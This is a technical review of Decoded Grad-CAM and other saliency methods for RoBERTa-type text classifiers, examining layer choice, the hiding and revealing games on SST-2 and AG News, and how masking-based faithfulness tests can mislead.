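A position's score is a linear estimate of how much the class score would fall if that position's hidden state were set to zero. This estimate can get worse the more layers there are above the chosen one. Suppose two words each contribute 3 to the class score, but the remaining layers pass the first word's contribution through unchanged, while each layer squares the second's. Removing either word would lower the score by 3. Gradient times input always gives the first word 3, but it gives the second word 6 with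 one layer left, 12 with two, and 96 with five. Real layers don't square their inputs, but they do multiply attention weights by values, and both depend on the input. The resulting errors can distort a saliency map because they differ from word to word.

So a higher layer should give better position scores, but it also gives the method more mixing to undo. If these were the only two effects, faithfulness would rise to a peak at a middle layer and then fall, and neighbouring layers would give similar results. The formulas don't show where the peak is or whether faithfulness there would be higher than at layer 0.

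### The hiding and revealing games

Hou and Castanon test faithfulness by playing two games with a trained classifier. Both rank the words of each text by saliency. In the revealing game, the text is fully masked at first, and the experimenter uncovers the highest-scored words one by one. If "bleak" drove the negative label, uncovering it should be enough to get the label back. In the hiding game, the experimenter starts with the complete text and hides words. A mask symbol replaces each hidden word, and the other positions can no longer attend to it. At set percentages of the text's length, the experimenter records how many texts in the data set the classifier labels correctly.

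The area under the accuracy curve (AUC) summarizes each game. It equals the average accuracy over the game because the horizontal axis runs from 0 to 1. A good ranking has a high AUC for revealing and a low AUC for hiding.

In the main text, Hou and Castanon describe the hiding game as hiding the least important words first, but in the appendix they describe hiding the most important first. The contradiction remains in the published conference version. The results show that the appendix must be right. If the least important words were hidden first, the classifier would see the same words as in the revealing game, in reverse order, and both games would have nearly the same AUC. For layer 7 on SST-2, the two AUCs are 0.867 and 0.609.

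The same argument applies to a random ranking, for which the two games are mirror images. Its AUC should therefore be the same in both, but on SST-2 it is 0.748 for revealing and 0.770 for hiding. Hou and Castanon averaged this baseline over 20 random orders, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The games probably differ in some detail that the paper doesn't mention, so comparisons within one game are safer than comparisons between the two.

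### Movie reviews

The SST-2 results for the smaller RoBERTa come from the 872 validation sentences, because the test labels aren't public.

| Scores on SST-2 | Revealing (higher is better) | Hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, undecoded | 0.797 | 0.713 |
| Layer 5, decoded | 0.832 | 0.640 |
| Layer 6, decoded | 0.854 | 0.617 |
| Layer 7, decoded | 0.867 | 0.609 |
| Layer 8, decoded | 0.836 | 0.660 |
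| Random order | 0.748 | 0.770 |

This looks like the peak that the trade-off predicts. Layer 7 is best in both games, layers 6 and 8 are a bit worse, and all four decoded layers beat layer 0. The improvement over layer 0 is also large. In the revealing game, layer 7 beats a random order by 0.119, compared with 0.049 for layer 0. In the hiding game, the margins are 0.161 for layer 7 and 0.057 for layer 0.

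The results have no error bars. Each of the 872 sentences accounts for about 0.001 of the score, so the revealing gap between layers 0 and 7 amounts to about 61 more correct sentences on average, and the gap between layers 6 and 7 to about 11. The first gap is hard to attribute to chance, but the second could easily reverse with a newly trained classifier.

Hou and Castanon also compare their method with three explainers from the AllenNLP Interpret package. "Simple" uses the gradient alone, "Smooth" averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, and "Integrated" is integrated gradients with 10 steps. These explainers ran on RoBERTa-large, a different and more accurate classifier, so their scores are not directly comparable with those of layer 7. Their AUCs lie between 0.795 and 0.804 for revealing and between 0.756 and 0.762 for hiding, and layer 7 seems to do much better on both. Hou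 and Castanon consider the larger model's higher starting accuracy a handicap for their own method, and they point out that layer 7 still stays ahead until about 70 per cent of the words are visible.

Model size could have the opposite effect when words are hidden rather than revealed. A larger model may cope better with missing words, so its accuracy would fall slowly whichever words were hidden first, and any explainer would score poorly. Running a random order on each of the two models would show how much of the gap comes from the model, but the SST-2 results list only one random baseline. Until someone runs the rival methods on the smaller model, the comparison with layer 0 is the most reliable.

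### News stories

The AG News results come from 7,600 test stories. The scores for the competing methods on this dataset come from ThermoStat, a package that supplies precomputed explanations for a RoBERTa of the same size as Hou and Castanon's.

| Scores on AG News | Revealing (higher is better) | Hiding (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, undecoded | 0.853 | 0.804 |
| Layer 6, decoded | 0.895 | 0.739 |
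| Layer 8, decoded | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| Layer 9, decoded | 0.879 | 0.774 |
| Shapley values | 0.905 | 0.567 |
| Integrated gradients, 25 steps | 0.897 | 0.661 |
| Occlusion | 0.894 | 0.731 |
| LIME | 0.851 | 0.792 |
| Random order | 0.829 | 0.841 |

Layer 6 again does better than layer 0 in both games. In the revealing game it nearly matches the best methods, but almost every method does well there, and even a random order reaches 0.829. A few words are usually enough to recognise a sports story. The hiding game separates the methods better. Compared with a random order, Shapley values lower the AUC by 0.274, integrated gradients by 0.180, occlusion by 0.110 and layer 6 by 0.102.

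The result for occlusion is the most favourable to Decoded Grad-CAM, which matches it with a single backward pass, while occlusion slides a three-token window across the text and reruns the classifier each time. The win over LIME means less because LIME fits a simple model to the classifier's predictions on altered copies of the text, and here it had only 25 copies. That is too few to determine the 40 word scores in a 40-word story. DeepLiftShap, which approximates Shapley values, did no better than a random order (0.823 and 0.842), so beating most of the explainers on the list is not a demanding test.

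Hou and Castanon object that several of these competing methods measure how predictions change when tokens change, which amounts to optimizing for the hiding game. This objection clearly applies to Shapley values and occlusion, but less to integrated gradients, which shrink the embeddings towards a baseline and never mask a word. Integrated gradients are computed through all twelve layers and still beat every decoded layer in the table, narrowly in one game and clearly in the other.

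The methods may also have been explaining different classifiers. For one story about a Dutch music retailer, the probability of the predicted topic is 0.997 for the ThermoStat methods and 0.991 for Decoded Grad-CAM. The other example stories show similarly small differences, so the ThermoStat methods probably ran on another fine-tuned copy of RoBERTa. Two copies trained on the same data are likely to behave alike, which makes this a smaller problem than the RoBERTa-large comparison on SST-2.

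The pattern across layers is less regular on news than on SST-2. Layer 9 does better than layer 8 in both games. Layer 7, the best layer on SST-2, isn't among the three Hou and Castanon single out as best on news. They plot curves for all the layers but give AUCs only for the best ones.

### A second score

Hou and Castanon repeated the games with "Simple", decoded from layers 5, 6 and 7.

| "Simple" scores | SST-2 revealing | SST-2 hiding | AG News revealing | AG News hiding |
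|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, undecoded | 0.799 (larger model) | 0.756 (larger model) | 0.883 | 0.765 |
| Layer 5, decoded | 0.816 | 0.687 | 0.866 | 0.762 |
| Layer 6, decoded | 0.828 | 0.694 | 0.891 | 0.716 |
| Layer 7, decoded | 0.835 | 0.689 | 0.847 | 0.774 |

On SST-2, all three decoded layers beat the undecoded score, but that score again comes from RoBERTa-large, so the improvement could come from the choice of layer or from the smaller model. AG News is the more informative test. There, only layer 6 improves on layer 0 in both games, and its lead in the revealing game is just 0.008. Layers 5 and 7 do worse than layer 0 in the revealing game, and layer 7 is also slightly worse in the hiding game.

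Layer 6 does much better than both its neighbours, which is odd. In the revealing game, layer 7 scores 0.044 worse than layer 6, averaged over more than 300 stories. Brunner and colleagues found that a single layer of BERT changes the hidden states only a little, so neither the linear estimate nor the amount of mixing should change that abruptly. The output head may happen to decode layer 6 of this particular classifier better than layer 7. Fine-tuning the classifier again from several random starting points would show whether layer 6 still does better.

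On AG News, much of the gain from Decoded Grad-CAM is available without decoding. Moving from layer 0 to layer 6 with the original score raises the revealing AUC from 0.853 to 0.895. Staying at layer 0 and switching to "Simple", which doesn't multiply the gradient by the input, raises it to 0.883, about 70 per cent of the same improvement. In the hiding game, the switch gives 60 per cent of the improvement from changing layers.

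The benefit of a middle layer depends on the task, the type of score and the exact layer chosen, so it is narrower than the SST-2 results suggest. A user who chose layer 7 based on SST-2's movie reviews and applied it to news with the "Simple" score would get a less faithful map than from layer 0.

Hou and Castanon chose their best layers using the same texts on which they report results, which makes those layers look better than they would on new data. This bias is probably small on SST-2, because four neighbouring layers all beat layer 0. It could matter more on AG News, where the results are erratic. Choosing the layer on half of the texts and reporting results on the other half would remove the bias.

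A new user would have to run the games on their own data, and they would need labelled texts because the games measure accuracy. This weakens one of the method's advantages, that it works without labels. The user could easily avoid the need for labels by counting how often the classifier repeats its original prediction instead of how often it is right. This would arguably measure faithfulness better, since a saliency map should explain wrong predictions as well as correct ones.

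### Do layer roles explain the best layers?

Hou and Castanon explain these results using the layer roles described by Rogers and colleagues and by Jawahar, Sagot and Seddah. Their best layers roughly match the middle layers of BERT, below the more task-specific ones. They add that semantic tasks, such as detecting randomly replaced nouns or verbs or swapped clauses, often involve the parts of a text that are most useful for classification.

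The connection is weak because detecting that two clauses are in the wrong order tests sensitivity to order, whatever the task is called, and a classifier that sorts news into sports and business hardly needs that ability.

Mohebbi and colleagues studied similar tasks in BERT by training a separate probe on each layer, and their results support only part of the explanation. When the probes estimated the number of words in a sentence, accuracy fell from 0.91 at the first layer to 0.44 at the last. Information about exact positions therefore seems to fade, as Hou and Castanon assume. But probes in the upper half of the network did well at detecting when two neighbouring words had been swapped. The upper layers may still encode whether the word order is wrong, even if they lose the exact position of each word.

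Grammatical information can also be decoded at every layer, where probes for the tense of the main verb and for whether the object was singular or plural had an accuracy above 0.82. Probes only test whether information is present, so RoBERTa's sentiment classifier may not use it.

A simpler explanation is that plain gradients work poorly across many layers, as the AttnLRP results on subject-verb agreement already suggested. The result for integrated gradients on AG News also supports this explanation, because that method goes back to layer 0 too. Hou and Castanon could answer that rival methods have an unfair advantage in the hiding game because they pick structurally important words, whose removal produces strange inputs that confuse the classifier. That would explain the hiding result, but integrated gradients also have a small lead in the revealing game.

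### Two changes at once

The biggest gap in the experiments is a missing control. The layer-0 baseline is undecoded and the middle-layer scores are decoded, so the comparison changes the layer and the decoding at the same time. On SST-2, the four possible combinations look like this, with the revealing AUC first and the hiding AUC second:

| | Undecoded | Decoded |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0 | 0.797 / 0.713 | no AUC given |
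| Layer 7 | no AUC given | 0.867 / 0.609 |

The most important missing result is the revealing score for undecoded layer saliency at layer 7. If it were about 0.86, the whole gain in faithfulness would come from using a higher layer. If it were about 0.80, the gain would come from decoding through the output head. It could even be below 0.797, in which case the layer 7 scores would be useless without decoding. Hou and Castanon did not add this control to the conference version, although it requires no new model and very little extra computation.

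The work of Mohebbi and colleagues gives some reason to expect undecoded scores to do quite well. They scored each position at each layer with

$$\frac{\partial y_c}{\partial \bar h}\cdot h_i ,$$

where $\bar h$ is the average hidden state that the probe reads and $y_c$ is the probability it gives to the correct answer. They then assigned the score directly to the token at that position. The results often made sense. When they swapped "at" and "the" in a sentence, the scores of those two tokens rose, and across the test set the scores lined up with the swapped words more closely after the first few layers. In the tense task, the word endings "ed" and "s" had high scores throughout. RoBERTa showed very similar patterns.

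For sentence length, they also found that full stops and the end marker had the highest scores in the upper layers. These scores may be faithful, because the states at those positions retained information about length, but a score on the end marker doesn't show a user which words mattered. Each probe was a new classifier trained on one layer, so the scores explain the probes rather than a decision made by the whole network. The results show that undecoded scores can be informative above layer 0, but not how such scores would perform in the hiding and revealing games.

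A fair control would have to treat repeated words as the decoded method does, giving all copies of a word a single score. If a story mentions "hockey" in the headline and again in the text, decoding gives both copies the same rank, so the hiding game tends to remove them at about the same time. Undecoded scores could rank them far apart, leaving the classifier with one copy after the other is hidden. This could give decoding an advantage unrelated to how well the head decodes a hidden state. Adding up the undecoded scores for all copies of a word would remove that advantage. Both versions should exclude the start and end markers from the ranking.

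Shuffling the decoding weights between positions would also help, because it removes the link between a position and its words. If shuffled weights did nearly as well as real ones, the method's success would come from something else, such as the head's preference for certain words.

### Choosing a layer from the model's own readout

An alternative to trying every layer would be to work out where the model makes up its mind. Nguyen (2026), in *IG-Lens*, does something like this for models that predict the next word. The method divides the probability of the predicted word among the layers so that the shares add up exactly. Let $f(h)$ be the probability that the model's final normalization and unembedding give to that word when they read the hidden state $h$. For a chosen list of layers $L_1, L_2, \dots$, the share of layer $L_j$ is

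$$f(h_{L_j}) - f(h_{L_{j-1}}) ,$$

and the first layer on the list takes the difference from a baseline, which is the average hidden state over the sequence. Nguyen derives this by integrating gradients along a path from each state to the next. The end result is just the difference between two successive readings of the logit lens, which also makes it very cheap to compute.

In a 16-layer Llama model's answer, "The capital of Vietnam is Hanoi", the word "capital" had gained most of its probability by layer 12 and "is" by layer 13. The two tokens that make up "Hanoi" gained most of theirs at layers 15 and 16. If words in the same short sentence gain their probability at such different layers, a fixed layer for a whole data set may be a crude choice for classifiers as well.

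Each layer's share depends on which layers are on the list. Layer 12 was the first on Nguyen's list for this example, so its share of 0.959 for "capital" includes everything that happened in earlier layers. The word may have been readable well before layer 12.

A version for RoBERTa could apply the classification head to the start marker after each layer. If the probability of "negative" jumped between layers 9 and 10, much of the relevant information would have reached the marker by layer 10, and position scores from that layer on would tend to concentrate on the marker. That would be a reason to use layer 9 or below, and the check would need no labels. This is only a suggestion, and it has the same problems as any use of a head on layers it wasn't trained for.

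Nguyen acknowledges two limits of IG-Lens. The method ignores the effects a hidden state has through the layers above it, which are what a position score measures. Nor has anyone shown that removing the layer where a word becomes readable hurts the prediction. Nguyen proposes an experiment to test this but hasn't run it, so IG-Lens doesn't yet provide a tested way to choose a layer for saliency.

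### Are one-step gradients good enough inside the model?

Whatever the layer, Decoded Grad-CAM multiplies a hidden state by one gradient, taken at one point. Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, include a close relative of this score in a large comparison on generative models. They ask which of a model's attention heads and feed-forward blocks produce its preference for the right answer. For each component, the one-step score is

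$$\big(h(b) - h(s)\big)\cdot\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h}\bigg|_{b} ,$$

where $b$ is the real input, $s$ is a contrasting input with a different right answer, $h(b)$ and $h(s)$ are the component's outputs on the two, and $\ell$ is the model's preference for the answer to $b$. If $h(s)$ were zero, this would be gradient times activation.

The test resembles a revealing game for components. It keeps the highest-scored ones as they are, replaces the rest with their values from the contrasting input, and measures how much of the original preference remains. The result is an area under the curve again, although it can exceed 1 because a part of the model can prefer the right answer more strongly than the whole model does. These are averages over 12 combinations of task and model on the validation set:

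| Method | Average area |
|---|---|
| Random order | about 0.25 |
| One-step gradient | 0.46 |
| Integrated gradients, 5 steps | 0.82 |
| Integrated gradients, 10 steps | 1.30 |
| Integrated gradients, 30 steps | 1.29 |
| One gradient per example, at a random point on the path | 1.31 |
| AttnLRP | 1.32 |
| Matryoshka attribution | 2.06 |

The one-step gradient does only slightly better than a random order, and for three of the four models it did no better than random on the task of completing a sentence with the right person's name. Using ten steps instead of one almost triples its average score. Arora and colleagues found that the weak gradient methods rank the attention heads much as their own method does, and make most of their errors on the feed-forward blocks.

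The paper's own method learns its scores by training. At each step it draws a random number of components to keep, replaces the others, and adjusts the scores so that the model keeps its preference. This requires a set of example inputs, so the method can't directly replace a saliency map of one review. Without training, it reduces to a form of integrated gradients and scores 1.33.

The row with one gradient per example needs no more computation than the one-step method, but it takes the gradient at a random point between the two inputs instead of at the real input. This works because the scores are averages over hundreds of examples, so the randomness cancels out. A map of a single review has no such average and would need gradients at several points. Still, the result suggests that the real input is often an unrepresentative place to measure the gradient.

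This evidence applies only indirectly to Decoded Grad-CAM. Arora and colleagues study models that generate text, and they rank parts of a model over a whole data set, whereas a saliency map ranks words in one text. Their average of 0.46 also covers components from all depths, so it doesn't show whether one-step gradients get more reliable in the upper layers. The trade-off described earlier implies that they should. But every layer above layer 7 also contains a feed-forward block, so starting at layer 7 avoids only some of these blocks in the model.

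The AttnLRP experiment suggested earlier would also work with integrated gradients, computed along a path from a baseline hidden state to the real one. If one-step gradients are the main weakness, better position scores should help layer 0 more than layers 6 and 7, shrinking the advantage of starting in the middle.

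## What masking tests can show

Hiding words can change a classifier's label either because the classifier relied on those words or because the masked text is unlike its training data. For example, if hiding "bleak" and "desperate" changes the label of "unflinchingly bleak and desperate", the classifier may have relied on those two words. But its training data contained no reviews with gaps like these, so hiding other words might have changed the label too.

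The main objection to masking tests is that hiding words produces text unlike what the model was trained on, which researchers call out-of-distribution input. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh, 2024) credits Hooker and colleagues (2019) with asking whether these tests measure how informative the hidden words were, or only how well a model handles unnatural text. It also cites Hase and colleagues (2021), who point out that a word's measured importance can then depend on the model's prior leanings instead of what it learned from the task. Hooker and colleagues suggested retraining the model on partly erased inputs, so that inputs with gaps are no longer out-of-distribution. Retraining takes a lot of computation, and it tests a different model from the one the saliency map was meant to explain.

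### Both sides hide words in the same way

Hou and Castanon suspect that hiding structural words creates strange inputs, which inflate the results of competing methods in the hiding game. They don't test this, and the same doubt applies to their own method's results, because every method in the games hides the same number of words at each step in the same way, and a review without its adjectives is also abnormal text.

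Masking words in random order gives some idea of how much harm the gaps do by themselves. On AG News, accuracy averaged 0.841 over the whole test with random masking, so this classifier stays fairly accurate even when a lot of text is missing. The average was 0.567 when Shapley values set the order. The strangeness of the masked text could explain that lower figure only if the Shapley method selected words whose absence is unusually disruptive but not informative. This is possible, and masking only function words such as "and" and "the" would be an easy check. If accuracy fell quickly, the objection to the rival methods would have some force.

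RoBERTa's pre-training on texts with mask symbols doesn't fully prepare it for the games, because pre-training masks only a small share of each text, while the games mask up to all of it. Hou and Castanon also block attention to hidden positions, so the classifier receives a text with gaps instead of mask symbols.

A strange input can also push a classifier towards a default answer. Once every word is hidden, all reviews of the same length look identical and must get the same label. If that label is "negative", the strangeness of the input alone will lower accuracy on positive reviews and leave it unchanged on negative ones. Separate curves for the two classes would show this effect, but the published AUCs combine the classes.

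Strange inputs are less of a problem for the revealing game. Its early inputs are even stranger, but their strangeness doesn't help the classifier find the correct label, so a classifier that gets most reviews right after seeing two words must be using those words. This is evidence that the words are sufficient by themselves, but it doesn't show how the classifier used them in the full text. For example, revealing "bad" before "not" would produce the wrong label, even if the classifier had relied heavily on both words in the full text.

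### Hiding part of a word

Zhao and Aletras (2023), in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics*, try to make the intervention gentler. The usual metrics remove a method's top words completely, or keep only those words, and measure the change in the predicted class's probability. This treats all the top words alike, whatever their scores. Soft masking instead removes part of each word's vector. If word $w$ has a score $a_w$ between 0 and 1 and an embedding $x_w$, the altered embedding is

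$$x'_w = x_w \odot e_w, \qquad e_{w,k} \sim \mathrm{Bernoulli}(a_w),$$

where each entry $e_{w,k}$ is 1 with probability $a_w$ and 0 otherwise. A word with a score of 0.8 keeps about 614 of its 768 features, and a word with a score of 0.2 keeps about 154. This version tests sufficiency, meaning whether the highlighted content is enough for the prediction. To test comprehensiveness, or how much the prediction suffers without that content, the probability becomes $1 - a_w$.

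Zhao and Aletras judged the metrics by how often each metric rated a real saliency map above random scores. They used BERT-type classifiers on four tasks, with five saliency methods. The average rate rose from 0.394 to 0.529 for comprehensiveness and from 0.349 to 0.462 for sufficiency.

These are improvements, but random guessing would score 0.5. Ties probably explain some of the low rates. The hard comprehensiveness metric gives zero to any removal that doesn't lower the probability, and a tie counts against the real map. The comparison also assumes that real maps are more faithful than random ones, which is part of what a faithfulness test is supposed to check.

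Switching from the hard comprehensiveness metric to soft masking nearly reversed the order of the five methods (rank correlation −0.8). Integrated gradients beat random scores most often under the hard metric but came fourth with soft masking. DeepLift, which compares each neuron's activation with a reference value, moved from fourth to first. However, the soft-masking rates only range from 0.514 to 0.561, so small changes could reorder the methods again.

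The objection also applies to soft masking, because a partly erased embedding is not the embedding of any real word. Soft masking may still do less damage, because the model receives some input at every position.

### Fixing the share of words kept

With soft masking, a method that gives higher scores overall keeps more of the text, and this alone can improve its sufficiency score. The hiding and revealing games don't have this problem because the same number of words is hidden at each step for every ranking.

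Huang and Chan found this in a version of the soft metrics that Zhao and Shan proposed in 2024 for generative models. On IMDb reviews with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, random saliency scores kept 80 words on average and had a sufficiency score of 0.132. Integrated gradients kept 18 words and scored 0.089. Only Huang and Chan's own method, Grad-ELLM, did better than random. It kept 62 words and scored 0.138.

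Their π-Soft metrics raise all of a method's scores to a power $\gamma$, chosen for each text so that the average equals a target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{w=1}^{m} a_w^{\gamma} = \pi .$$

Here $m$ is the number of words, and $\pi$ is the expected share of them that the test keeps. Suppose two methods score the four words of the short review as follows:

| | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| unflinchingly | 0.40 | 0.16 |
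| bleak | 0.90 | 0.81 |
| and | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| desperate | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Average score | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| Expected number of words kept | 2.00 | 1.26 |

The two methods rank the words identically, but A keeps more of them and would probably look more sufficient. With a target of $\pi = 0.5$, A needs $\gamma = 1$ and B needs $\gamma = 0.5$. B's scores are the squares of A's, so taking their square root makes them equal to A's, and both methods get the same result. With real methods, the scores still differ after this step, and the metric compares those differences.

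The metric then measures how far the altered input moves the model's whole distribution over next words. Huang and Chan use the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that share no possible outcome. Let $\Delta_{\text{keep}}$ be the distance after keeping words according to their scores, $\Delta_{\text{remove}}$ the distance after removing them, and $\Delta_0$ the distance when every embedding is zero. The two metrics are

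$$\text{π-Soft-NS} = \frac{\max(0,\ \Delta_0 - \Delta_{\text{keep}})}{\Delta_0}, \qquad \text{π-Soft-NC} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{remove}}}{\Delta_0},$$

for sufficiency and comprehensiveness. Higher is better for both. Huang and Chan average 15 random draws at each of 19 targets from 0.05 to 0.95, and report the area under the curve.

In Huang and Chan's formula, each draw keeps or zeroes a word's entire embedding, whereas Zhao and Aletras drop individual features. Each altered input is therefore missing whole words, just as in ordinary masking. Their metric makes the comparison between methods fairer, but Huang and Chan acknowledge that the altered inputs may still differ from natural text.

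Grad-ELLM had the best average comprehensiveness of nine methods on both Llama and Mistral, though its number of layers was tuned on the same metrics. It scored 0.919 against the next-best 0.887 on one model, and 0.520 against 0.517 on the other. The larger margin depends entirely on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about a passage. Several methods scored above 2 on BoolQ because removing some words changed the output more than removing all of them. On the other four datasets, Grad-ELLM averages 0.55. Value Zeroing, which zeroes each token's representation in turn, and plain attention lead with 0.57, although random scores beat both in the published average, which includes BoolQ.

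No method clearly won on sufficiency, and the choice of test mattered about as much as the choice of dataset. Huang and Chan ran an ordinary insertion test, much like the revealing game, on the three classification datasets, and Grad-ELLM came seventh of nine on both models. They also repeated the π-Soft tests with the attention weights frozen at their original-text values, so that gaps couldn't change the attention. On one of the two models, this dropped Grad-ELLM from first to seventh on comprehensiveness.

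### Replacing words instead of removing them

Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh replace words instead of leaving gaps. A saliency method picks the top 10 per cent of words, and a second language model, the editor, replaces them with words meant to change the label. If the label doesn't change, the editor replaces the top 20 per cent, and so on up to 50 per cent. A more faithful method should need fewer replacements. To train the editor, they hid between 5 and 50 per cent of the words in each text, gave the editor the text's label, and had it restore the original.

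To check whether the edited texts looked normal, they measured how improbable each text was to the classifier, which was itself a language model (Gemma, with 2 billion parameters). They counted a text as out-of-distribution if it was less probable than 99 per cent of the original texts. The table shows the percentage of altered SST-2 texts over that limit when they ranked words by gradient size:

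| Replacement | Fine-tuned Gemma | Instruction-tuned Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Editor (Pythia, 1.4 billion parameters) | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Editor (GPT-J) | 0.7 | 8.3 |
| Deleting the words | 0.3 | 19.9 |
| Blocking attention to them | 0.1 | 80.9 |
| Mask symbol | 0.0 | 94.8 |
| Symbol for an unknown word | 0.6 | 97.5 |

The fine-tuned column favors Hou and Castanon's games, which also use fine-tuned classifiers, though it would also weaken their complaint about the rival methods. But Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh explain that fine-tuning makes a model worse at detecting unusual text, so its probabilities may not reliably flag such text. Better evidence for the games is that all seven ways of replacing words ranked the saliency methods similarly for the fine-tuned model, while only the three editors agreed well with one another for the instruction-tuned model.

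The counterfactual test also ranks the methods differently from the hiding game. On SST-2, with the fine-tuned Gemma and the smaller Pythia editor, gradient size needed an average of 33.5 per cent of the words, gradient times input 40.5, random choice 44.6 and integrated gradients 45.7. Integrated gradients were among the best methods on AG News in Hou and Castanon's hiding game, but here they did no better than random choice. The two results don't directly contradict each other, because the model and dataset differ and Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh used five integration steps instead of 25. On AG News with the instruction-tuned Gemma, no method consistently beat random choice.

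A fluent replacement makes the input less unnatural than a mask does, but it also gives the classifier new evidence. If the editor turns "bleak" into "uplifting", the label may change because "uplifting" is a strong word, even if the classifier had hardly used "bleak". A saliency method could therefore score well by picking places where an opinion word would fit. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh warn of a related problem, that the editor may change the label by exploiting the classifier's shortcuts.

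Researchers can also change the model instead of the test. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model, Steerling-8B, to restore masked words at every level of masking, so it learned to treat the mask symbol as "no information at this position". Fine-tuning a RoBERTa classifier on randomly masked reviews would make the games fairer tests of that classifier, but they couldn't show whether the published maps were faithful to the original one.

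### Comparing a map with equally many random words

Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, argue that any intervention brings its own distortions, so a test should use more than one and compare each result with chance. Their method keeps the 20 per cent of words with the highest scores and alters the rest. Let $p$ be the original probability of the prediction, $p_{\text{keep}}$ the probability after the change, and $p_0$ the probability for an empty input. The share of the prediction that survives is

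$$\frac{p_{\text{keep}} - p_0}{p - p_0} .$$

They repeat this with 50 random word sets of the same size. The win rate is the percentage of random sets that the saliency map beats, so a map no better than chance should have a win rate of about 50%.

In one example, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive and gives an empty input 0.50. If the test keeps "gorgeous" and "seductive" and deletes everything else, the probability is 0.72, which preserves 79 per cent of the increase over the empty input, and the win rate is 92 per cent. If the test instead replaces the other words with words from unrelated texts, the probability falls to 0.61, which preserves only 39 per cent of the increase, and the win rate is 68 per cent.

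Basu and Chakraborty applied both interventions to seven language models on four tasks. For attention-based maps, changing the intervention moved the win rate across their 55 per cent threshold in 5 of the 28 model-task pairs. The biggest change was for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model deciding whether one sentence follows from another, where the win rate dropped from 86.4 per cent with deletion to 42.6 per cent with filler words. Gradient-based maps stayed at about 83 per cent for the same model and task, so they had the higher win rate only with filler words. Most of the other changes were much smaller.

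The direction of the change varied too. Filler words usually gave higher win rates than deletion on long IMDb reviews, but more often gave lower ones on shorter texts. Deletion therefore doesn't inflate the win rate of every saliency map. In generative models, mask symbols can give much lower win rates than deletion. On SST-2 with GPT-2, the win rate of attention was 59.8 per cent with deletion and 12.9 per cent when an unknown-word symbol replaced the removed words.

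When words were deleted, the saliency maps did worse than randomly chosen words in 18 of 56 combinations of model, task and saliency method, and 14 of those 18 used gradients. About half of the 18 were within five points of 50 per cent, so they may be no worse than chance. In the clearer failures, the maps scored words like "a" at the start of a sentence above the adjectives.

The results for BERT are the most relevant to the classifiers here. On SST-2, LIME beat random words significantly on 11.4 per cent of sentences, and integrated gradients, attention and gradients did so on none. These zeros may understate how well the methods did, because the procedure makes small non-zero percentages almost impossible. With 100 random sets per text, the lowest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. If the correction for multiple tests covers all 500 sentences together, as the description suggests,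 that value only counts as significant when at least 50 sentences reach it. A result of zero can therefore mean that as many as 49 of the sentences had the lowest possible p-value.

Basu and Chakraborty also found almost no correlation between a map's win rate and its overlap with words people marked as important. This fits Jacovi and Goldberg's warning against confusing faithfulness with plausibility.

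### A fair test of layers

ICE would suit a comparison of layers best, because it needs only a ranking of the words. The sizes of Decoded Grad-CAM's scores have no fixed meaning, so a metric that treats them as probabilities would partly test the rescaling method. The π-Soft adjustment also can't handle the many zeros that the final ReLU produces. A zero stays zero whatever the power, so if 30 per cent of the words score zero, no $\gamma$ can raise the average score above 0.7.

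The comparison should use one fine-tuned classifier and the same texts and random sets for every layer. It should score each layer with and without decoding, using the same position-score formula and treatment of repeated words throughout, and the same threshold $\tau$ for all decoded versions. Each method should hide the same number of positions, because hiding a repeated word removes several at once. It would also be better to rank the words before the final ReLU, because otherwise all words with negative totals tie at zero and their masking order depends on an arbitrary tie-breaking rule.

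For the interventions, I would choose masking, to stay comparable with the published games, and replacement with fluent text.

The replacement text should come from a separate model. RoBERTa's output head already supplies the decoding weights, so also using it to fill the gaps could bias the test in favour of the decoded scores.

The tests would need a modest amount of compute. With 872 SST-2 sentences and 50 random sets each, the random baseline takes 43,600 forward passes for each intervention and share of hidden words, and the same baseline works for all layers. Testing layers 0 to 12 with and without decoding adds about 23,000 passes. The most useful result would be the difference in win rate between two layers on the same sentence, averaged over all sentences and reported with a confidence interval. A pass mark would exaggerate small differences near the threshold.

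If layer 7 beat layer 0 with both interventions, strange inputs would probably not explain its lead. If it won only with masking, its advantage in the original games might come from how the classifier reacts to gaps. If undecoded scores at layer 7 did as well as decoded ones with both interventions, decoding would need another justification, such as making the maps easier to read.

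## How the layer and the decoding change readability

Hou and Castanon test readability by counting how many words are important for more than one class, reasoning that a strong sign of a positive review shouldn't also be a strong sign of a negative one. They call this a human measure, but no people took part in the test.

### The token-overlap test

The test begins with a list of important words for each class. It takes all the texts that the classifier assigned to class $c$, adds up each word's saliency over those texts, and multiplies the total by a rarity weight:

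$$T^c_w = \mathrm{idf}(w)\sum_{x:\,\hat y(x)=c} S_w(x) .$$

Here $S_w(x)$ is the score of word $w$ in text $x$, and $\hat y(x)$ is the predicted class. The inverse document frequency (idf) weight comes from 50,000 random Wikipedia articles. Its usual formula is $\log(50{,}000/n_w)$, where $n_w$ is the number of articles that contain the word. The weight keeps common words off the lists, and summing over many texts reduces the influence of words that mattered in only one text.

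If $L^c_k$ is the set of the $k$ words with the highest totals for class $c$, the overlap is

$$O_k = \frac{1}{\binom{C}{2}\,k}\sum_{c<c'}\big|L^c_k\cap L^{c'}_k\big| ,$$

where $C$ is the number of classes. The four AG News topics form six pairs, so for the top 50 words the formula divides the number of shared words by 300.

| Shared words among the top 50, AG News | Shapley values | Decoded Grad-CAM, layer 6 |
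|---|---|---|
| World and Sports | 20 | 0 |
| World and Business | 16 | 6 |
| Sports and Business | 19 | 1 or 2 |
| World and Sci/Tech | unreliable | 1 |
| Sports and Sci/Tech | 3 | 0 |
| Business and Sci/Tech | 4 | 1 |

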